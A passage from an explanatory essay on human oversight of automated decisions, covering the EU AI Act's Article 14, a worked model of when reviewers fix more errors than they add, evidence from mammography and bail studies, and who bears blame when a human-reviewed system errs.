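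Article 14 requires that overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, decide not to use it in a particular situation, reverse its output and stop it. Most of these abilities belong either to the corrective role, such as overriding an output, or to the resilience role, such as monitoring for anomalies and halting the system. Being able to interpret an output would help a caseworker write a claimant's letter, but Article 14 creates no duty towards the claimant. Article 86 separately entitles people affected by certain decisions to an explanation. Article 14 doesn't mention hearing the person concerned, so if it protects dignity, it does so indirectly, by making wrong decisions rarer.

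The legislators did prescribe a procedure for one use, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by matching faces on camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This slows deployers down as well as catching errors. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. But the mistakes of two officers looking at the same blurred image and the same confidence score won't be independent, so the share of false matches that both confirm could be much closer to one in five.

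The two-person rule has a wide exception. EU or national law can exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the rule is considered disproportionate. Police and border forces are the most obvious users of this technology, and a false match can lead to an arrest. However, a legislature must create the exemption, so a police force cannot exempt itself because it finds the rule inconvenient.

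Under Article 26, the agency, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks, and suspend use if the system appears dangerous. It remains free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

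That freedom matters a good deal for the caseworker. The provider has to design oversight for customers whose caseloads it doesn't know. It might build a clear screen, warn of the system's weaknesses and instruct deployers to have a trained person verify every flag. The agency can then train the caseworker and give her authority to overrule the system, but still assign her 150 flags a day. Each organisation could document that it had done its part. The requirement that oversight be effective should cover this, but a regulator would have to examine the provider's design and the caseworker's workload together.

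### When the European duty begins

None of this binds the benefits agency yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

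Sources give different dates for the regulation because they refer to different steps. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position, which matches the final text, on 16 June 2026. The regulation was signed on 8 July, the date in its title (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

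In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the reform's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little of the people overseeing them could make the same criticism of the delay. The extra time is useful to an agency buying a system now if the agency uses it to work out what its caseworkers can do.

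### Software that a doctor can check

Sector rules are written for a particular kind of product and the people who use it. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decision and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, even if a professional can review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 guidance that it has since revised, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, said that software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify either, because a doctor is unlikely to have time for that review.

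This rule regulates the machine more lightly only if a human can correct its errors. It takes account of the professional's expertise, the time available and whether the evidence is open to inspection, all of which Canada's total either omits or obscures. Its weakness is that a doctor who can check a recommendation may not do so. A vendor qualifies for the exemption through the software's design and intended use, without anyone having to measure how often doctors catch its mistakes.

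The FDA's approach would also work poorly in other settings. It relies on a trained professional who has an independent duty to the patient and their own evidence. Michigan's staff could work through the software's decision trees themselves and still repeated its mistakes. An exemption for benefits software that a caseworker "can independently review" would have covered a system like that.

The EU has moved one sector, machinery, out of the general scheme. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 regulation adopted a "sectoral approach" for machinery because applying the machinery law and the AI Act together might lead to overlaps. Oversight requirements for AI in machines will therefore come mainly through machinery law. That makes sense for a factory robot, because engineers already have detailed rules about guards and emergency stops, and no one is waiting for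 a written explanation of the robot's decisions.

### Tiers, a general duty and sector rules compared

Fixed tiers are the most predictable. A Canadian department can find out before it builds anything whether a person will have to make the final decision, and can budget for the staff. That answer may change, because officials have repeatedly revised the assessment's criteria and scoring (Kaye, 2024, *AI Governance on the Ground*), and departments must update their answers on a schedule. Article 14 is much less predictable for a provider, who can't tell from the text whether a caseworker needs four minutes or forty to review a flag. Technical standards will have to supply some of the detail. Sector rules are predictable for a product that resembles the ones the regulator had in mind.

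The tiers fit the setting less well than their careful questionnaire suggests, because the method adds up scores for things that don't compensate for one another. A system could score all 52 points for impact, with the worst available answer to every question about rights, health, money and reversibility, and still land in Level II if it scored no more than 32 of the remaining 117 points. It could do so by having clean data and a simple algorithm, and no human would need to make the decision. Conversely, a harmless system that draws sensitive data from many places can land in a higher tier than it needs. A general duty avoids these problems, since a regulator can take any of the seven features into account, including the caseload. But the duty fits the setting only if somebody does that analysis, and Article 14 leaves it largely to the organisations that will pay for the resulting oversight.

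Departments can also easily manipulate the tier of a system that scores near a boundary, because they score themselves and a few points can move it across the line between Levels II and III. Under the tool's instructions, respondents who don't know an answer choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it benefits departments that haven't looked into the answer. A department that has never asked whether a wrong decision can be reversed gets the same points as one that has established that it can. The main protection is that assessments are published. Anyone can read the employment insurance assessment and see the same paragraph pasted under many questions, and a claimants' group could challenge it.

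Under the European approach, organizations are most likely to evade the requirements by arguing that a system isn't high-risk or by appointing a suitably trained overseer who has no time to oversee. The first is harder for the benefits agency because the Act's exemption for minor or preparatory tasks doesn't cover systems that profile people. No equally simple rule prevents the second, and outsiders have no published answers to read. Under a sector exemption like the FDA's, vendors have an incentive to add an explanation to the screen whether or not anyone will use it.

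A drafter could keep most of the predictability of tiers and avoid the worst effects of adding up scores by letting certain answers determine the human role, whatever the total. If a wrong output could deprive someone of income or liberty, a person would have to decide before it took effect. An unknown answer would count as the highest risk until the agency found the answer. The agency would also have to publish how many cases each reviewer handles, a figure that neither Canada's score nor Article 14 requires.

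## Testing whether a reviewer will correct errors

A caseworker with a manageable caseload and full authority to overrule the fraud detection system can still make the agency's decisions less accurate. She will clear some claimants the system flagged wrongly and some it flagged correctly, and her review reduces mistakes only if the first group is larger.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

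Let *e* be the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. Let *d* be the reviewer's detection rate, the share of those wrong outputs that she corrects, and let *f* be her false override rate, the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Review removes errors at a rate of *d* × *e*. It adds them at a rate of *f* × (1 − *e*), because 1 − *e* is the share of outputs that were correct to begin with. Review therefore reduces errors only if

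*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the fraud system produces 10,000 flags a year, of which 5% are wrong. The caseworker has a detection rate of 40% and a false override rate of 3%. She clears 200 of the 500 wrongly flagged claimants, which leaves 300 errors, but she also clears 285 of the 9,500 correctly flagged claimants. The agency ends up with 585 wrong decisions, compared with 500 without her review.

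The 3% rate applies to nineteen times as many flags as the 40% rate, so the caseworker introduces more errors than she corrects. Her review improves accuracy only if *d* divided by *f* exceeds the odds that the AI was right. Those odds are 19 to 1 here, and her ratio is only about 13 to 1. To break even, she would have to raise her detection rate to 57% or cut her false override rate to about 2.1%.

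The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is to improve on. If only 1% of the 10,000 flags were wrong, the same false override rate would add 297 mistakes, with only 100 to fix. Reviewing every flag would then lower accuracy even if the caseworker caught all 100 errors. For review to improve accuracy, she would first have to get her false override rate below about 1%.

The agency can't learn any of this by counting overrides. The caseworker in the example changed 485 flags and confirmed the other 95%. A colleague who changed 485 incorrect flags would have the same confirmation rate but would leave 15 mistakes instead of 585. To tell the two apart, the agency must determine the right answers for a sample of cases, using better evidence than either the AI or the reviewer had.

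### Unequal mistakes and the cost of looking

The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad, but the agency may reasonably think it worse to stop an honest claimant's income than to pay a fraudulent claim. Let *M* be the cost of leaving a wrong flag in place, *W* the cost of wrongly clearing a correct one, and *c* the cost of each review. Review is then worthwhile if

*d* × *e* × *M* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *W* + *c*.

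If the agency sets *M* at €3,000, *W* at €1,000 and *c* at €20, clearing 200 honest claimants is worth €600,000. The 285 wrongly cleared claims cost €285,000 and the reviews cost €200,000. That leaves a benefit of €115,000, so the caseworker is worth employing despite making the system less accurate.

That result depends heavily on the €3,000 figure. If the figure is below €2,425, reviewing every flag costs more than it gains. The agency should settle the figure before it sees how the reviewers perform, because otherwise a manager could choose one that favors keeping or abolishing the reviews.

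### Sending only the doubtful cases

The agency could instead have the caseworker review only the flags the system is least certain about. Suppose the 1,000 least certain flags contain 300 of the 500 errors.

| Flags reviewed | Mistakes fixed | Mistakes added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| The 1,000 least certain | 120 | 21 | 401 |
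| Only the other 9,000 | 80 | 264 | 684 |

With selective review, the same caseworker, with the same skill, reduces errors by a fifth. All the net damage from reviewing everything came from the 9,000 flags on which the system was fairly sure and usually right. Selective review also does better financially, with a benefit of €319,000 at the costs given above. Reviewing the remaining flags would be worthwhile only if the agency put the cost of a wrongly stopped payment above €5,550.

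This depends on the system being less certain about the files it gets wrong. A thousand files flagged at random would contain about 50 errors, and reviewing them would fix 20 and add 28 or 29. Files the system is unsure about may also be harder for people. If the caseworker's false override rate rose to 10% on those files, she would fix 120 mistakes and add 70. Above about 17%, she would add more mistakes than she fixed.

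Selective review also leaves 200 wrong flags that no caseworker sees, including any where the system is confidently wrong. A law may require a person to look at every stopped payment for reasons other than accuracy. In that case, the agency could demand stronger evidence, such as a payslip, before the caseworker overrules one of the 9,000 more certain flags. If that cut her false override rate on those flags to 0.5%, she would add 44 mistakes and would need to catch only 22% of the 200 wrong flags to break even.

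Reviewers may prefer to focus on doubtful cases too. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline grades. The study did not test whether focusing on borderline grades caught more errors.

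### What the breast-screening trials compared

Some of the largest tests of people working with AI come from breast screening, where years of follow-up reveal which women had cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

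The final results, published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), show 1.55 interval cancers (those found between screening rounds after a scan that seemed normal) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the difference, 82 cases against 93, as 12% fewer. But the statistical uncertainty runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial established that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, not that it prevents interval cancers. The evidence for better detection is firmer. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI.

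MASAI is good evidence that AI can improve radiologists' work, but it is weak evidence on whether they correct the AI's errors, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. A meta-analysis by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, has the same limitation. Across 13 studies and 1.03 million screens, it found that AI-supported reading detected as many cancers as reading by two people and recalled about as many women for further tests. Neither study proves that human oversight works, because both compare radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it.

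Another trial went further and removed the human reader from scans that the AI classed as low-risk. Allegretto explains in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read about a third of the scans. According to France's Institut national du cancer (2026), detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women while workload fell by 63.6%. The recall rate also rose by 14.8%, too much for the researchers to conclude that it was no worse than under the usual method. A screening service could therefore stop having radiologists read most scans without detecting fewer cancers, provided it accepted more recalls.

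### When specialists overrule the AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested correction much more directly in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took the records of 45,602 women from two London screening centres and replaced the second human reader with a Google AI system. One centre sent disagreements between the AI and the first reader to arbitration, and the other sent every proposed recall. Twenty-two specialists, working in pairs, then decided whether to recall each woman. With 39 months of follow-up, the researchers could also count cancers found later.

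| | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer whom the process recalled | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer whom it left alone | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Applied to the 723 women with cancer and the 44,879 without, these percentages mean that the specialists cancelled about 3,860 needless recalls and about 117 correct ones. Their detection rate was 73% and their false override rate was 25%. That false override rate would be far too high for the benefits agency, but here more than nine in ten of the proposed recalls were mistaken, so the specialists corrected far more mistakes than they introduced. Their work was worthwhile on balance only if missing one of these cancers is less than 33 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, and many people would say it is worse than that.

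The AI had recalled 93 of the women with cancer whom the specialists decided not to recall. For 84 of them, other experts had marked where the cancer was. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those cases, which gave the specialists some reason to distrust it, but in 24 it had marked only the cancer. The service mostly lost the chance to find cancers earlier. Before arbitration, the process with AI detected 32.4% of the cancers that would appear between screening rounds. After arbitration it detected 8.8%, not far above the 5.9% that human readers detected without AI. The specialists' decisions had no effect on patients, and the specialists might have been more cautious otherwise.

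*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which readers overruled an AI during live screening. The AI picked out 1,345 scans for an additional look. The readers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. They dismissed more than half of the additional cases after looking at the women's earlier mammograms. A stricter setting would have sent them 896 scans and found 10 of the 11 cancers. The other 449 scans yielded one cancer and ten more recalls, and reading them would take perhaps seven hours at the usual 59 seconds each. Many screening services would probably accept the extra reading and recalls to find one more cancer. Nobody can tell from the recalled women alone how many cancers the readers wrongly dismissed.

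In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the Google system, working alone, found 54.1% of cancers on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, while the first human reader found 43.7%. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly fewer than the reader's 95.2%. When the researchers connected it to live systems at twelve sites, the incoming scans differed enough from the earlier ones that it needed a new threshold for recalling women.

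An organisation therefore can't simply copy *e* from a vendor's brochure. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, puts the average accuracy of AI alone at 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but gives a likely range of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new screening programme. A caseworker or radiologist who improves on an AI at the bottom of that range might make the results worse with one at the top. More evidence is coming from Britain's National Health Service, which has begun recruiting for a trial of AI-assisted screening that will invite nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026)).

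### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large city on the American east coast, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges received a risk score for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override for any reason. They overrode the recommendation in 18% of all cases, and in more than half of the cases where the tool recommended detention.

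As with parole, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, and lenient judges see more misconduct simply because they release more people. To get round this, the researchers relied on the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the conduct of those defendants indicates roughly how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The researchers used this to estimate how much misconduct would follow if release depended on the tool alone, and they compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate.

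The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate (missing a court date or being arrested again) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. Random overrides are harmful whenever the machine is usually right. If the benefits caseworker overturned a tenth of the flags at random, she would fix 50 mistakes and add 950 new ones.

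The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they made better use of facts that the tool lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

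Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to grade individuals reliably, so an agency would struggle to identify its own best tenth of reviewers and let only them overrule the system. The results also might not carry over to better-informed reviewers. The judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything new about the defendant. A caseworker who telephones claimants is much more likely to learn something new about them.

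### What people know that the machine does not

A tester might deliberately show reviewers wrong scores to see whether they correct them. At one child-maltreatment hotline, a technical glitch caused the risk-scoring tool to display wrong scores. Chouldechova (2022) and co-authors used the glitch to study whether call workers, who hear the allegation as well as seeing the score, were more likely to overrule the tool when its score was wrong. In many such cases, the workers overruled it appropriately. This is encouraging, but scores distorted by a glitch may be easier to spot than a working model's ordinary errors.

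The evidence that parole officers correct errors is more ambiguous. Assamidanov and Powell (2023) found in *Striking a Balance* that when officers chose stricter supervision than an algorithm recommended, reoffending fell. The officers may have recognised dangerous people whom the algorithm had missed. But if strict supervision reduces reoffending in almost anyone, the result is only weak evidence that officers can choose the right people.

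Extra information helps only if the reviewer weighs it well. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions improved radiologists' average accuracy only when the radiologists also received contextual information. In London, though, three-quarters of the women with cancer whom the specialists wrongly turned away had earlier mammograms on file, compared with half of all the cases that went to arbitration. In about two-thirds of the mistaken cases with earlier images, the specialists said the images had changed their decision. These images may have reassured them about real cancers, although the same kind of evidence let the GEMINI readers dismiss false alarms quickly.

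A reviewer can also improve accuracy by making different mistakes from the AI. In London, before arbitration, at least one of the AI and the first human reader had flagged 65.4% of the women with cancer, while two human readers had flagged 55.7%. Some of that advantage came from recalling more women overall, but much of it was in cancers that would otherwise have been found later. Arbitration then removed most of the gain. Combining different skills helps little if the person making the final decision dismisses whatever they wouldn't have noticed themselves.

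Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve performance where the people were better than the AI, and to reduce it where the AI was better. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for a combination that does better than either the person or the AI alone, and treat it as the most demanding standard for oversight. When the AI is better than the person, synergy is the same requirement as the condition on *d*, *e* and *f*.

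People can also help with unusual cases, because a system's training data may include few like them. The London researchers excluded 4,354 women from the AI's part of the study, for example because they had implants or an unusual number of images. In practice, two human readers would still examine those scans. Selective review might otherwise miss the cases that most need a person, so the benefits agency could similarly send caseworkers any claim of a type that was rare in the training data, even if the system's confidence was high.

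A low detection rate isn't always the caseworker's fault. Before sending her for more training, the agency should check whether her files contain enough evidence to find errors and whether she has the power to restart a payment.

### Bias under human review

Lawmakers often want a reviewer to catch discrimination as well as factual errors. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers catch discrimination in an experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

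The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers under time pressure and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version used neither. In the summer of 2023, each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, with advice from the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

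The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one, even though the researchers had warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not for Germans. The generic AI led them to favour men over women and to discriminate against Italians. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

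The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second needs some care because the professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant was two grades ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They presumably reduced the effect of the generic AI's preferences, compared with letting it decide alone, but added some of their own. They also had no interview or reference to consult, so they could not have discovered that an applicant was better than the AI predicted. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

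Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour they observed as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time than they did by making their own choices. Yet the generic AI shifted participants' decisions towards men, which shows that people can follow an AI's advice too little overall and still adopt its bias.

Automation bias is easiest to measure by comparing reviewers who see the machine's answer with others who judge the same cases unaided. If caseworkers spot 70% of the errors unaided but only 40% after seeing the machine's answer, the difference measures the bias. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, similarly compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40%. This influence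 is a bias only if the advice was wrong or the judge gave it too much weight. The recommendation may also have influenced judges by reducing their fear of blame.

That distinction makes the AI Act's duty hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that proving over-reliance often requires knowing the correct outcome, which may be impossible. It also objects that the Act makes the provider responsible for awareness of the bias, although some of its causes lie in the deployer's organisation. An agency would learn far more from running the unaided comparison on cases with known answers than from a certificate that its caseworkers had attended a course on automation bias.

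### Better systems and fading skills

Much of this evidence concerns AI that is no longer new. MASAI used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). The bail tool was a points system introduced in 2016, and the Joint Research Centre's models were random forests, an older machine-learning method, trained on 528 people. The bail tool's age probably matters less than it seems, since Angelova and colleagues found that its scores predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated algorithm did. In the other settings, a newer system with fewer errors would raise the standard reviewers have to meet. If the share of an agency's flags that are wrong falls from 5% to 1%, the agency should test its caseworkers again, because the odds they have to beat rise from 19:1 to 99:1.

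Reviewers' skills may be changing too. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament warned that people who trust a system above their own judgement "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". Most of the radiologists in MASAI presumably learned to read mammograms without AI, so their detection rate may not be a good guide to that of later radiologists who have always had an AI's marks on the screen.

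In the benefits example, suppose the caseworker's detection rate falls from 40% to 25% over several years. When she reviews only the 1,000 doubtful flags, she now fixes 75 mistakes and still adds 21, so her work remains useful but its net benefit has nearly halved. If she reviews all 10,000, she fixes 125 and adds 285. She would also be a less reliable backup for the agency if the system failed.

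Selective review could speed up this decline by further narrowing the range of claims she sees, and her false override rate could also rise. The agency could have her decide a small random sample of claims before she sees the system's answer. This would take some time and cause a few extra mistakes, but it would keep her in practice and provide the unaided decisions needed for comparison when measuring automation bias.

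## Deciding who answers for the outcome

In the earlier example, the caseworker clears only 200 of the year's 500 wrong flags. The other 300 claimants lose their payments, and her name is on every file. The agency could record these as 300 human errors, as 300 software errors that a person didn't catch, or as the predictable result of a review process that catches 40% of mistakes. Under each description, a different party would have to explain the outcome and perhaps pay compensation.

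### When blaming the reviewer is fair

Crootof and colleagues argue that it can be legitimate to hold someone responsible for a final decision if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Their example is a doctor using software that, according to its maker, only presents information for the doctor to weigh. Under that description, the doctor keeps authority over the treatment and is therefore responsible for it, but may not have time to read the evidence.

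Suppose the benefits system flags a man because it averaged his wages over a quarter, so he seems to have worked while claiming. The caseworker would need all four to be fairly blamed for confirming the flag.

| Condition | What the caseworker needs | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Authority to clear the flag without a manager's signature | Agency |
| Information | Weekly payslips, and a screen showing that the flag rests on an average | Agency and provider |
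| Judgement | Training, and enough experience of ordinary claims to recognise seasonal work | Mostly the agency |
| Time | Long enough to read the payslips and phone the claimant | Agency |

If she had all of this and confirmed the flag without opening the payslips, she deserves some blame. If something was missing, responsibility should move to whoever could have supplied it. The agency chose a caseload of 150 flags per seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves three minutes for each. But the conditions can be partly met, since three minutes is too short for a phone call but long enough to open an attached payslip.

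*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses the philosopher Sarah Sterz and her co-authors, who give a slightly different list. Their overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the power to intervene, the self-control to act on their own judgement, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Self-control is a useful addition because a reviewer can know that a flag is wrong and have the authority to clear it, but still lack the nerve. Whether she is at fault depends on what happened to the last person who cleared a flag. The Polish advisers had only formal power to intervene, because their managers discouraged overrides.

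It is harder to judge fairly when the agency looks at one file at a time, because any single missed payslip looks like carelessness. But an agency that has measured a detection rate of 40% knows in advance that roughly 300 wrong flags will get through. The agency can check by giving the disputed file, unlabelled, to ten of the reviewer's colleagues. If six of them also confirm the flag, the fault is probably in the work they all share, and disciplining one of them won't correct it.

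Chiodo and colleagues also identify a trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it. When a person and a machine exchange information throughout a task, each exchange reveals something about how the machine is working, so the result is easier to explain, but it is harder to tell who caused it. Suppose the caseworker chooses which employers' records to compare, the software recalculates the score, and she then asks for another comparison. A wrong finding could come from her choices, the calculation or the combination. If she only clicks once at the end, responsibility is easy to attribute, but she learns very little about the flag. Chiodo and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, although a log of every step would at least show who chose what.

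### Crumple zones and sponges

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang studied court cases and official reports on American aircraft accidents involving autopilots. They found that control had shifted steadily to the machine while responsibility stayed with the pilot. Elish called the pilot a "moral crumple zone" because the pilot takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

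Elish and Hwang also used the term "liability sponge" for a human who absorbs legal and moral liability after something goes wrong. A crumple zone, Crootof and colleagues explain, also protects somebody or something else. A caseworker who has to compensate a claimant for a mistake she could not have prevented is a liability sponge. She is also a crumple zone if the inquiry stops at her "human error" and nobody examines the software, the people who bought it or the manager who set her caseload. Even a person who deserves blame can be a crumple zone, because others may have contributed to the same accident and escaped notice.

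The two problems need different remedies. The agency could promise to pay any damages awarded against the caseworker, so that she would no longer absorb the financial liability. But no one would examine the software unless the agency also had to investigate the system after each serious error.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) add in *The accountability vacuum* that people in this position do much of the work that makes the machine reliable. In the benefits example, the 200 wrong flags that the caseworker clears never reach a claimant, so the system appears more accurate than it is. The 300 she misses look like her mistakes. An agency can avoid this by counting all 500 as system errors before it counts anything against her.

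The death of Elaine Herzberg shows that one party can be convicted over an accident while another pays the victim's family. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with members of her family within weeks. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, but charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers, and found that the software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

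### What investigators found on the *McCain* and the 737 Max

The US Navy reported in November 2017 that the USS *John S. McCain* collision was avoidable and blamed it mainly on complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures. The captain later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, as did a chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering console. The Navy had also dismissed the admiral commanding the fleet, so it didn't blame only the people aboard.

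In 2019, the NTSB instead concluded that the main cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The crew's confusion, their failure to follow the emergency steering procedure, and the captain's use of manual mode contributed. The NTSB also found that the touchscreen design made errors more likely. The Navy then decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

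A better-prepared crew might have recovered the steering in time. But the helmsmen met hardly any of the conditions for being held fairly responsible. They didn't understand the console, the display hid the one fact they needed, and the collision came about three minutes after they came to believe they had lost steering.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, the company stressed that an existing procedure would have stopped the movement and that another crew had used it on the same aircraft the day before. Pilots had been told about MCAS by the time of the second crash, and Boeing's chief executive said afterwards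 that the crews had not completely followed the procedures. Some American politicians suggested that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

Indonesian investigators found mistakes by the crew and maintenance staff. They also found that Boeing had made poor assumptions about how pilots would respond, had let MCAS rely on a single sensor and had given pilots no guidance on MCAS. The NTSB added that Boeing's safety assessment had not tested how pilots would react when the fault set off several other alarms at once. According to a congressional investigation, the company had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

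The pilots could switch off the motor that MCAS was using, but the Indonesian crew lacked the information to know why they should, and neither crew had much time. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond reliably. When they reacted as people tend to when alarmed, the company could say they had failed to follow procedure. A provider that instructs a benefits agency to have "a trained person verify every flag" makes a similar assumption if it never tests whether a trained person can do so.

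### Where the law puts liability

Courts still often hold the person using the machine liable. Crootof and colleagues cite research showing that American judges regularly attribute accidents involving robots to a human in the loop. The courts' treatment of lawyers is a fairer example of user liability. Rule 11 of the US federal rules of civil procedure requires a lawyer who signs a court filing to make reasonable inquiries about its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented and stood by them when challenged. The lawyers could have looked up the cases, knew how to do so, and had the power to delete them. A caseworker who can't see why the software raised a flag has very little of that knowledge or power.

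The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the recast Product Liability Directive, puts liability on the provider. It treats software as a product and an AI developer as its manufacturer. A person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. They must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but courts must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a design that made effective oversight impossible might count as breaking such a rule.

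Putting a human in the loop gives a developer little protection under the directive. If a defective diagnostic system misses a tumour and a radiologist fails to notice, the developer still owes the patient full compensation, because a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce its liability. National law may let the developer recover some of the money from the hospital. Warnings cannot by themselves make a defective product safe, and courts must consider foreseeable misuse, including a user's lapse of concentration. A developer would therefore struggle to defend an unsafe system by pointing to an instruction to check every output, if it was foreseeable that people would stop checking.

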